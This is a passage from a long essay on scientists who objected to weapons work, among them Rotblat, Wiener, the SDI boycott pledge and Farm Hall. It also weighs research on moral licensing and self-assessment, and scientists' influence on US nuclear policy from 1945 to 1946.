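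Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project as a protector. In a 1985 article quoted in Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he recalled that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Germany from using one, and that he had never imagined using it, "not even against the Germans". He had doubts early on and was very unhappy about the work, but he continued in case the Germans found a shortcut, he said in an interview quoted in a biographical article, *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to go home. *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

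Rotblat gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same 1985 article. He told the British physicist James Chadwick that he wanted to leave. When Chadwick passed this on to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the chief showed Chadwick a thick file alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could show that the agents had invented the incriminating conversations. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

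Rotblat also tried to explain why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave. The reason they gave him most often was curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. He gave no numbers, and he was writing forty years later. Since he couldn't discuss the matter once he had said he was leaving, he had to rely on earlier conversations and on much later ones, when his colleagues knew what had happened.

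Rotblat's departure had no known effect on the project. Los Alamos could manage without him, and the cover story kept his colleagues from hearing his reasons and being persuaded by them. He had joined for the same reason as many of them and thought it no longer applied, which was the fact most likely to trouble them. Robert Wilson might at least have thought of leaving if Rotblat had told him why he was going.

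It is hard to blame Rotblat for keeping quiet, since he was a foreigner suspected of spying in wartime and was in no position to defy the army. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. But the ban on discussing his reasons began only when he announced that he was leaving. Before that he could talk to colleagues, and he did discuss the danger of an arms race with Bohr. A scientist who means to resign from a secret project should therefore argue before giving notice, because she may not be free to do so afterwards.

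Leaving may have eased Rotblat's conscience, but his influence came from what he did later. CERN Courier dates his decision to campaign against nuclear weapons to the bombing of Japan, months after he left. He helped to set up the British Atomic Scientists' Association and organised its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy to the public. His work with Pugwash followed. He could probably have done all this without leaving early, since Szilard and Rabinowitch, who stayed on the project, also became prominent campaigners.

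### Wiener's public refusal

In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1947) refused a request from a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. He argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not always innocent, and that the bomb scientists had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least with it. He also claimed that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. This was an overstatement, since a guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, and Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns.

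Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". He was glad the paper was out of print, because the request let him raise the moral issue. He was trying to change other scientists' minds, and told them about the letter so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests. In *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use.

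Wiener's refusal may have had even less practical effect than he thought. A reference in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) shows that a wartime report he wrote in 1942 came out as a book in 1949. It isn't clear that this was the paper the company wanted, but if it was, anyone could buy it two years after he refused.

Wiener gave up more than the time it took to write his public letter, so his protest is harder to dismiss as self-indulgent, even though no known government decision changed because of the letter. The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* explains that after the bombings he decided to have nothing to do with government or industry and to spend much of his time educating the public. In 1949, according to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, he turned down General Electric, which wanted him to advise its managers on automation, because he expected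 machines to replace workers. The letter's advantage over Rotblat's departure is that other scientists could learn from it that refusing was possible, and could disagree with his reasons.

Refusing future work doesn't stop others from using results they already have. The same history describes the botanist Arthur Galston. The American military built on his research to develop Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed in Vietnam. Galston had once believed he could avoid responsibility for harm by staying away from dangerous projects. He came to think a scientist has to "remain involved with it to the end", and joined the campaign that helped persuade President Nixon to stop the spraying in 1970.

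### The pledge against Star Wars

Wiener had acted alone, but in the 1980s thousands of scientists jointly refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan had proposed in 1983 and critics called Star Wars. In the summer of 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI funds. According to the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a dubious programme when it needed prestigious universities to win support in Congress. This argument from complicity applies even to researchers whose work would never be part of a weapon. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement that each application for funds would convey to Congress.

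According to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) reported the organisers' figure that 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had joined. By early 1988, *Science and the Military*, an issue of Science for the People, a magazine that opposed military research, put the total at more than 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide.

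The pledge almost certainly didn't leave the programme short of researchers. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the office dealing with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. On those figures, nine applicants in ten could have withdrawn and the office would still have spent all its money. Science for the People reported that SDI funding to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, then fell to $101.3 million in 1987, in constant dollars. The boycott may have lowered the quality of the applicants. James Ionson, who ran the university office and had orders to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. But he also said that most signers worked in irrelevant fields, in which case many of them gave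 up nothing by signing.

The organisers mainly hoped to influence Congress. John Kogut, one of the Illinois physicists, told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’*, that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reassess it. Politicians and officials appear to have noticed. Someone read the pledge into the *Congressional Record*, and General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, who had dismissed the opponents as a few diehards in 1985, said in 1986 that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact". Congress then tried to cut about $2 billion from the $5.7 billion that Reagan wanted for 1988.

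In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but he was not a neutral judge. A congressional aide told Science for the People that support for SDI had become very thin, but that he couldn't say how much the boycott alone had contributed. Other critics were active at the same time. In April 1987, an American Physical Society study found that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. Congress clearly heard the scientists, but nobody has shown that it would have voted differently without the pledge.

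The pledge also went further than many physicists wanted. The Christian Science Monitor described a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, who opposed deploying SDI by nearly two to one but favoured basic laboratory research on it by an even larger margin. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' concern about SDI but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. This is a good objection to shaming a graduate student whose supervisor has SDI money, but not to refusing the money oneself or giving others reasons to refuse it.

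### The case for staying

A pledge not to apply for grants made little sense for scientists at government and industrial laboratories, since most of them didn't need to apply for any. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories told Science for the People that, for them, promising not to work on SDI would be like saying they wanted to quit. Instead, more than 2,100 current and former laboratory scientists signed *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress only to limit SDI to exploratory research. The signers protested without quitting, and their closeness to the work may have helped, because nobody could easily say that they didn't understand it.

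The case for staying is that an insider has access to decision-makers, information that outsiders lack, and the power to moderate what the organisation does. Someone who leaves loses these advantages, and a more compliant person may take her place. Several advisers who lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb stayed in government advisory posts, and people considering resigning from AI companies now face the same choice. The case for staying is sometimes correct, but almost anyone who would prefer to keep her job can make it, so it needs evidence from the particular situation.

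Access to decision-makers isn't enough to change policy. Hirschman discussed former White House official James Thomson's account of how the Johnson administration tamed its own doubters about the Vietnam War. Colleagues listened to them politely, felt better for having heard the other side and carried on as before. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them as "Mr Stop-the-Bombing". When everyone expects a dissenter's objections, hearing them may make a bad policy look well considered.

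An insider who claims to have moderating power should therefore be able to point to a decision that changed because of her. Drafts from before and after she objected would be good evidence, especially if the minutes record no other reason for the change. Providing information also counts as influence if she told someone with authority a fact that he didn't know and would not have learned from anyone else. If she can't name a single such decision or fact after five years, she probably isn't moderating much.

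A scientist who stays to influence a project has to weigh what she has achieved against her own contribution to the work, including the credibility she lends it. Roy Woodruff managed research on X-ray lasers at Livermore. In 1985, he resigned as an associate director because, he said, Teller and a colleague were giving the country's leaders technically incorrect and overly optimistic accounts of the research. He had access and information, but he thought that staying in the post lent his technical reputation to their claims. A scientist can also withdraw only from the part of the work that is wrong, as Woodruff did by staying at the laboratory in a lower position and continuing to support the research itself.

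An insider should also decide in advance what would make her leave. The Los Alamos scientists who wanted to see the test before they joined the debate had in effect set themselves a date, but it came too late to be useful. The test took place on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima, when the military preparations were nearly complete.

The physicist Richard Ruquist's case shows how easily a scientist's limits can move. In the summer of 1986, after more than two decades of defence research, he did calculations that convinced him a missile shield would be inherently vulnerable. He carried on because SDI was still a research project that would take decades and he saw no immediate danger, though he later called carrying on "somewhat dishonest". He resigned in 1987, after the Secretary of Defense announced plans to deploy a system early. His distinction between research and deployment was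 reasonable, but he explained it after the event, so it is hard to tell whether he already had this limit or settled on it when he was ready to leave.

Tolland could avoid this uncertainty. If her director refuses to repair the air filters, she can write to a colleague outside the laboratory that she will resign and report the fault unless the director repairs them by 1 March. The letter doesn't guarantee that she will follow through, but it gives the director a reason to act and lets her colleague check whether she kept her word.

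## How far scientists' accounts of themselves can be trusted

Ruquist did not explain where he had drawn the line on missile defence until he had resigned. Scientists often describe their motives long after the decision, when they know how it turned out and what other people think of it. In a few cases, letters or recordings from the time also survive, and they don't always match the later account.

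### Teller's two explanations

Teller later told an interviewer that he had meant to collect signatures for Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. In his account, which appears in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Teller said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had managed to "talk me out of the right intention".

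In his 1945 letter to Szilard, Teller doesn't mention Oppenheimer and gives his own reasons for doing nothing, including that using the atomic bomb in combat might even be for the best.

Both explanations could be partly true. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, reports that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter and added in a handwritten note that he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "At least in the main points". So Oppenheimer may well have influenced him. Teller may also have written the letter knowing that the head of his laboratory would see it, in which case it isn't a perfectly candid record either.

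But the later version leaves out Teller's disagreement with Szilard about the bomb itself. Having given in to a persuasive boss is less embarrassing than having thought that destroying a city might be useful. The retelling also shifts the blame to Oppenheimer, who had lost his security clearance after a 1954 hearing at which Teller testified against him. According to Wellerstein, Teller occasionally went further and claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is very hard to reconcile with the letter.

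Teller was more candid in his 2001 memoirs, where he acknowledged that he had changed his mind. After rereading the letter, he wrote that he could not really agree with its author, "my earlier incarnation". He now thought that Szilard had been right about scientists' special responsibility, and Oppenheimer about their ignorance of politics. He also thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman.

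### What the German physicists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. They included Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in Germany's uranium project; his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker; and Hahn. On 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb.

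*Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records the conversations that followed. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of the atomic bomb. Weizsäcker said at dinner that, at the rate they had been going, they would not have succeeded in making one during the war. After the official announcement at nine o'clock, he said instead that the physicists hadn't wanted to do it, "on principle". Hahn replied, "I don't believe that", though he was thankful they had failed.

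Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium isotopes, didn't believe it either. He reminded Weizsäcker of a meeting in September 1939 at which two senior physicists had said that the work must be done. Weizsäcker answered that half the people had been against it. Bagge told another colleague that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he hadn't wanted the project to succeed. He said that might be true of Weizsäcker, but not of all of them.

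By the next day Weizsäcker said history would record that the Germans had produced a workable "engine", meaning a reactor, while the Americans and the English had developed "this ghastly weapon of war". Even the claim about the reactor was wrong, because the last German one never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

Heisenberg claimed only that he had never thought he and his colleagues would make a bomb, and that he had been glad "at the bottom of my heart" that they were working on a reactor. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and he was an unreliable witness even to his own recent conversations. On 6 August he recalled that about a year earlier someone had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered "No" with complete conviction. The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely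 possible. These were probably separate conversations, but it is hard to see how he could have sincerely given both answers at about the same time.

*Bomb Apologetics* quotes a 1959 letter by Max von Laue, another of the ten. Laue remembered that the group had developed their "version" in conversation over meals: they had not really wanted the bomb, either because they couldn't have finished it during the war or because they just didn't want it. Weizsäcker led these discussions, Heisenberg was mostly silent, and Laue heard no mention of "any ethical point of view". This account is also a memory, written down fourteen years later, but Laue had done no fission research and so had less to excuse.

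Bernstein and Cassidy dispute the claim that German physicists didn't build an atomic bomb because they didn't want to. One of their two main arguments is that in 1940 Weizsäcker voluntarily suggested to the German army's Weapons Bureau that neptunium, an element produced in reactors, could serve as an explosive. This is strong evidence because he did it before he knew who would win, but it doesn't show what he wanted by 1945.

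Critics also argue that Heisenberg didn't know how to build a bomb. On the night of 6 August, he admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 it would need. He then guessed that it would take a ball with a radius of 54 centimetres, weighing about a ton. A ball that size would actually weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could carry. A defender could say that a man who didn't want a bomb would have no reason to do the calculation. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer make the more flattering claim that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and kept that knowledge from Hitler.

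The internees also had reasons to care how they looked to both other Germans and the English. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end of the war, feared that other Germans would accuse them of sabotage. He also told Hahn that they couldn't say in front of the English that they hadn't tried hard enough. Weizsäcker said their strength was now that they were "un-Nazi". The physicists would seem both competent and decent if people believed they could have built a bomb but had refused.

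The recordings have limits too, because British staff transcribed and translated only the conversations that mattered to intelligence, and then summarised them. Still, the speakers didn't know anyone was listening, and colleagues who had been there could contradict them, as Hahn and Bagge did.

### Jungk, Heisenberg and the historians

The journalist Robert Jungk popularized the story of principled restraint in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* in 1956. The Danish edition included part of a letter in which Heisenberg suggested that he had moral doubts about atomic weapons when he visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. Bohr drafted several replies but never sent them, and his family released them only in 2002. In one he wrote that he had come away with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Both men were recalling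 a tense conversation some sixteen years later, so neither account settles what was said. Jungk later regretted helping to spread the story.

Historians' opinions of Germany's wartime physicists have changed more than once. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of the historian's book, describes the harsh early view that Goudsmit of the Alsos mission set out in 1947. Jungk's book and what Reed calls "self-serving statements by the principals themselves" then improved the physicists' reputation. The journalist Thomas Powers revived the favourable account in 1993. Bernstein and Cassidy think it absurd to suppose that Heisenberg understood bombs well in August 1945 and hid this from Hahn.

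The best defence of Heisenberg is a more modest one, from the physicist Klaus Gottstein. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. He thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. The Nazi leadership accepted this. This account explains why the news of Hiroshima astonished Heisenberg, without assuming that he deceived anyone. If it is right, his advice affected policy by giving the government a reason not to attempt a bomb. But the advice reflected a sincere overestimate of the difficulty, and his conscience need not have influenced it.

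Secret recordings have not ended the dispute. The historian Dahn (2021) points out in *The Use and Abuse of Nuclear History* that people have used them since 1945 to support radically different arguments. One reason may be that much of the dispute is about what the physicists wanted. On the night of Hiroshima, a physicist might have used the same words to report an old feeling honestly or to start making an excuse.

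Later books don't always add independent evidence. Armin Hermann, a former doctoral student of Heisenberg's, wrote a biography of him and sent him a draft. Heisenberg replied that he had read many paragraphs with pleasure. *A Romantic Genius?* counts this among three biographies that borrow themes from Heisenberg's own popular writings, so a story that appears in both his writings and the biographies may have only one source. Technical claims were also hard to check. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* explains that the Allies kept much of the German data secret until the 1970s. Until then, outsiders could not test Heisenberg's statement that his final reactor had been only slightly short of uranium.

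### Does doing good make people behave worse?

Teller and Weizsäcker may have been unusual, but psychologists have also tested how a good opinion of oneself affects behaviour in much larger numbers of ordinary people. If moral licensing is real, even an accurate account of a scientist's past good conduct could be a poor guide to what she will do next.

In a 2001 study, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked participants to choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best. This was a white woman for some participants, a Black man for others, and a white man for a control group. The other four were always white men. Some participants then read about a job selling cement to builders, which seemed to call for a stereotypically male personality, and said whether it would suit a man or a woman better. Others answered a similar question about race. People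 who had just had the chance to pick the woman preferred a man for the cement job more strongly than the control group did. The usual explanation is that they had already shown they weren't sexist, so they felt free to say something that might sound sexist.

In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies of such effects, with 7,397 participants, and found an average of 0.31 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They also found that published studies tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones. If researchers are leaving their failures unpublished, the average of the published studies will be too high.

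Statisticians can try to correct for the missing studies. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott used two methods. One uses how results change as studies get larger to estimate what an extremely precise study would find. It gave a moral licensing effect of −0.05, which is practically nothing. The other estimates how much more likely researchers are to publish a statistically significant result, and it gave an effect of 0.18.

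Several careful replications have failed as well. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's study online with 932 Americans, after a panel independent of any journal had reviewed their plan. The effect was close to zero for race. For gender it was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 and ran opposite to the prediction, so people who had been able to choose the woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. They also list earlier failures. Blanken's team found that writing favourably about oneself didn't reduce donations to charity, and another team found that buying environmentally friendly products didn't make people cheat.

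The newest pooled analysis, by Rotella and colleagues, suggests why the results vary. Before correction, the effect was 0.65 when participants knew someone would see their answers and 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correction, it was 0.51 with an audience and zero without one. If people were relying on their private self-image, an audience shouldn't matter so much. Rotella and colleagues suspect that people who have earned a good reputation can get away with behaving slightly less well in front of the same audience.

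The idea that being observed affects the results is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 11 of the 155 results, covering 546 people, came from participants who were clearly being observed, and the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The article's text and summary table are also inconsistent about how strong some of the evidence is. The original experimenters didn't set out to compare observed with unobserved participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the difference in results.

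### Moral disengagement

Moral licensing concerns people who have done something good. The psychologist Albert Bandura was more interested in how people do harm without feeling bad about it. He thought that most people have moral standards and avoid breaking them because they would feel guilty. He called it moral disengagement when people keep their standards but find a way not to apply them to what they are doing. He described eight ways, and there are examples of all of them in the history of weapons:

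- **Moral justification** is presenting harm as a means to a worthy end. Haber said that gas would save lives by shortening the war.
- **Euphemistic labelling** is using a harmless name. Scientists at Los Alamos called the bomb "the gadget".
- **Advantageous comparison** is pointing to something worse. Some Livermore scientists told Gusterson that working on nuclear weapons was more ethical than working on napalm.
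- **Displacement of responsibility** is passing it to someone with more authority. Bridgman passed it all the way up to God, who "put the facts there".
- **Diffusion of responsibility** is spreading it so thinly that nobody feels any. An engineer who designs one switch in a warhead can think of the warhead as everyone else's work.
- **Disregarding or distorting the consequences** includes not thinking about them. Gerlach said at Farm Hall that he had been "afraid to think of the bomb".
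- **Dehumanisation** is treating the victims as less than human. American wartime cartoons drew the Japanese as vermin, which may have made it easier to work on a weapon for use against their cities.
- **Attribution of blame** is holding the victims responsible. People have said that Japan brought Hiroshima on itself by attacking Pearl Harbor.

Bandura's list is useful for noticing excuses, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular statement is one. The Livermore scientists, for instance, may be right about napalm. Anyone who defends weapons work will eventually say something that fits one of his categories, and so will anyone who defends surgery, which also involves hurting people for a good reason. A better sign of disengagement is that the speaker never checked the claim, or kept repeating it after it had turned out to be false, as Haber did with gas.

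### How researchers rate themselves

Most of the licensing experiments used students or people recruited online. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) studied researchers in *Bounded research ethicality*. In late 2022 they invited everyone who worked at a state-funded Swedish university and had a doctorate or was studying for one to take part. Of the 33,290 people invited, 11,050 replied.

The respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research, reporting methods openly and trying not to harm people, animals or the environment. They then rated how well they followed the rules compared with other researchers in their field, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). About 44 per cent rated themselves above their colleagues, 55 per cent level with them and fewer than 1 per cent below them.

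About 29 per cent of them also said that researchers in their own field followed the rules better than those in other fields, and only 8 per cent said they followed them less well. Medical researchers gave the most favourable ratings of both themselves and their field.

Hardly anyone claimed to be worse than a typical colleague, which suggests that these beliefs are inflated. If 44 per cent really are better, a fair number of people should be worse. Lindkvist and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people may not have answered the survey, but it would be odd if nearly all the careless researchers were among the two-thirds of invitees who didn't reply. Lindkvist and colleagues' own argument for inflation, that most people can't be better than the median, is weaker because fewer than half claimed to be better. The survey data don't show which respondents were wrong, and many of the 44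 per cent may have described themselves accurately.

To catch individual mistakes, one would have to compare what researchers say with what they did. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* comes closer to this for animal experiments. Of the researchers surveyed, 44 per cent said their latest paper reported assigning animals to groups at random, but reviews of published papers generally find this in about 27 per cent. For calculating in advance how many animals were needed, the figures were 18 and 0.5 per cent. Not all of the gap is exaggeration, because the reviews covered other people's papers and conscientious researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the difference between 18 and 0.5 per cent is hard to explain without some exaggeration.

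### From the laboratory to the adviser's office

The Swedish survey gives the firmest reason for caution about scientists' accounts, because it shows that scientists flatter themselves much as other people do. But it covers university researchers and everyday research practice, and included nobody employed by a weapons laboratory or an AI company. Only one of its eight rules is about avoiding harm. The other seven are about honesty, openness, order and fairness, and a physicist could follow them all while designing a warhead. Weapons advisers and company researchers have at least as much reason to think well of themselves, since their pay or access may depend on the work, so they are probably no more modest. This inference is reasonable, but the survey didn't test it.

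The licensing research applies to scientists much less well. In a typical experiment, a person does a small good deed and faces a small temptation a few minutes later, which is quite different from signing a petition against a weapon and joining another weapons project five years later. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) summarises studies in which good deeds led to licensing when they were recent or required no sacrifice, while distant deeds or those that required sacrifice led people to keep behaving well. Resigning from a laboratory is a sacrifice, so on these findings it should make a scientist more consistent. Donnelly also warns that researchers don't understand this difference well. With so many failed replications, it would be unwise to explain anyone's career this way.

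If Rotella and colleagues are right about reputation, scientists need the closest scrutiny when the people observing them admire them. Colleagues who know an AI researcher as careful may question her less when she approves a rushed release. This is only a guess, because the observed participants in those experiments were mostly dealing with strangers, whereas her colleagues will see the results of her decision and can hold it against her for years.

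In 2026 the Swedish group, joined by Daniel Västfjäll and another colleague, published a survey of how researchers and ethics reviewers judge misconduct and questionable practices. According to Linköping University (2026), opinions varied more between individuals in the same field than between fields. This is a reason not to assume that all physicists or all biologists share the same ethical views. The survey doesn't show whether researchers who think highly of themselves behave any worse.

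These studies justify some general doubt about scientists' flattering accounts of themselves, but they can't establish whether a particular scientist is telling the truth. Evidence from the time can reduce or confirm that doubt. Suppose Tolland says in her memoirs that she worried about the air filters from the start. A dated repair request would support her, and so would the memory of a director who disliked her. If she has only a clear recollection of having worried, it deserves about as much weight as Teller's recollection of his right intention.

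## What scientists changed in American nuclear policy, 1945 to 1950

A motive like Teller's is hard to check, but scientists' influence on a decision is easier to check because officials left minutes, memoranda and diaries. Good records of this kind exist for the bombing of Japan, the control of atomic energy after the war and the hydrogen bomb. They show whether officials heard the scientists, whether they considered an option or changed their decision because of them, and whether the outcome changed.

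### The bombing of Japan

Officials had settled most of the questions the Franck committee addressed before it finished its report. The Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on the bomb, met on 31 May 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence, a member of the Scientific Panel, suggested at the meeting that a demonstration might convince Japan to surrender. The others feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. They preferred to bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning. On 6 June, Stimson told Truman that the attack should come as soon as possible.

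Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the Panel, had briefed his staff on these conclusions on 2 June. The Franck committee wrote its report in response, and Compton sent it to Stimson on 12 June. Stimson asked the Panel for its view. The Panel rejected a demonstration on 16 June, and the Interim Committee agreed with the Panel on 21 June.

Officials therefore considered a slightly different proposal from the one the Franck committee had made. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the committee had proposed demonstrating the bomb to US allies to help later talks on arms control, while the Panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. An explosion on a barren island might have helped the talks even if it did not help end the war.

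Even the answer to the Panel's question was less obvious than its short memorandum suggested. Von Hippel and Yoshida considered a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting damage to inspect. A forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been better, because the flash would have been visible from the city and the bomb would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this might have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities. Like many historians, they believe the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria influenced Japan's leaders more than the atomic bombs did.

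Lawrence had already suggested a demonstration, so the Franck committee added only the idea of inviting the allies. Its report didn't change the decision to bomb Japan, but it may have had a small indirect effect on what Truman told the Soviet Union. On 6 June he and Stimson planned to stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons. The Panel, replying to the Franck Report, recommended telling Russia and three other allies before the bomb was used, and on 21 June the Interim Committee concluded that Truman should mention a new weapon at the coming Potsdam conference. He did so in July without saying that it was atomic, and Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Stimson made a much bigger change on his own authority when he removed Kyoto from the target list because of its cultural importance and Nagasaki took its place.

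Szilard's petition to Truman did worse, because Truman never saw it. WGBH, an American public broadcaster, reports that General Groves had the petition classified and made sure nobody showed it to the president. Accounts differ on how many people signed, partly because only some count Szilard himself among the 70 names on the final version. The Federation of American Scientists' essay *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, about Robert Gilpin's 1962 book of the same name, mistakenly attributes the 70 signatures to the Franck Report.

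Officials read the Franck Report, which made a strategic argument, and ignored the petition, which made a moral one, but the difference in argument may not explain the difference in reception. Compton had access to Stimson and used it in early June to pass on the report, whereas the petition was ready only in mid-July and had to get past Groves. Truman didn't read the petition, so its moral language can't have put him off.

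### The Chicago poll

That July, Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported to Compton that the section chiefs had shown the questions to people individually, and that each person had put the number of the closest option in an envelope. The 150 votes divided as follows:

| Option | Votes | Share |
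|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective, militarily, in bringing a prompt surrender at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
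| 4. Make no military use of the weapon, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three options add up to 87 per cent, which supporters of the bombing can cite as acceptance of military use, but the last four add up to 85 per cent, which opponents can cite as rejection of going straight to the most effective attack. Gizmodo quotes a writer who remarked that the results "seemed to fit the needs" of whoever was using them. Foreign Policy In Focus published the poll under a headline suggesting that if officials had listened to the scientists, there might be no Hiroshima Day to observe.

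The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over an empty stretch of coast. It could also mean bombing one city and then asking for surrender, in which case Hiroshima was the demonstration and 61 per cent had voted for something like it or harsher. The contrast with "full use" doesn't settle which was meant, since full use might mean bombing many cities. Voters gave only the number of their choice, so nobody can now tell what most of them had in mind. Only 13 per cent opposed any military use in the war. Those who wanted a demonstration first but didn't rule out military use were closer to Szilard's petition, which also allowed for an attack if Japan refused fair terms.

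### Civilian control

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists' new organisations said little in public because the War Department had asked them to be discreet. On 3 October 1945, Congress received the May–Johnson bill. According to *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021), the bill would have put all atomic energy under a commission of soldiers and civilians, with up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules. The Truman administration, the army and Oppenheimer all supported it.

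Many physicists thought the bill would ruin their field. They argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage research, and that the world needed international controls. Scientists at Los Alamos were divided, partly out of loyalty to Oppenheimer, but by the end of October scientists at all four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

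Most of these campaigners had no previous access to power. Drueding notes that Lawrence, Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and the chemist James Conant, all of whom already advised the government, took no part in the movement.

Truman withdrew his support for the May–Johnson bill before the end of November. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill for civilian control, and after many changes it became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians.

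This is the best evidence from the period that scientists changed what would otherwise have happened. The administration expected its bill to pass, and the country's most famous physicist supported it, but the bill was effectively dead within two months of the scientists starting to campaign. Some doubt remains, because McMahon was ambitious and had his own reasons for wanting a bill with his name on it. But the scientists gave him a cause and a supply of expert witnesses, and it is hard to see who else would have turned a dull bill about administration into a national argument.

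The scientists won less on secrecy. McMahon's first draft supported spreading scientific information about atomic energy, but Congress tightened the bill's secrecy rules after a spy case became public in February 1946. Drueding adds that opponents portrayed scientists who objected to the changes as potential spies.

A sense of duty probably made the campaign possible, since young researchers don't usually leave their laboratories to lobby senators. But much of what they said was practical. They knew from experience how military secrecy had slowed their work, and senators had no better source on this. They also stood to benefit, but that doesn't make what they said about secrecy less true.

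### International control

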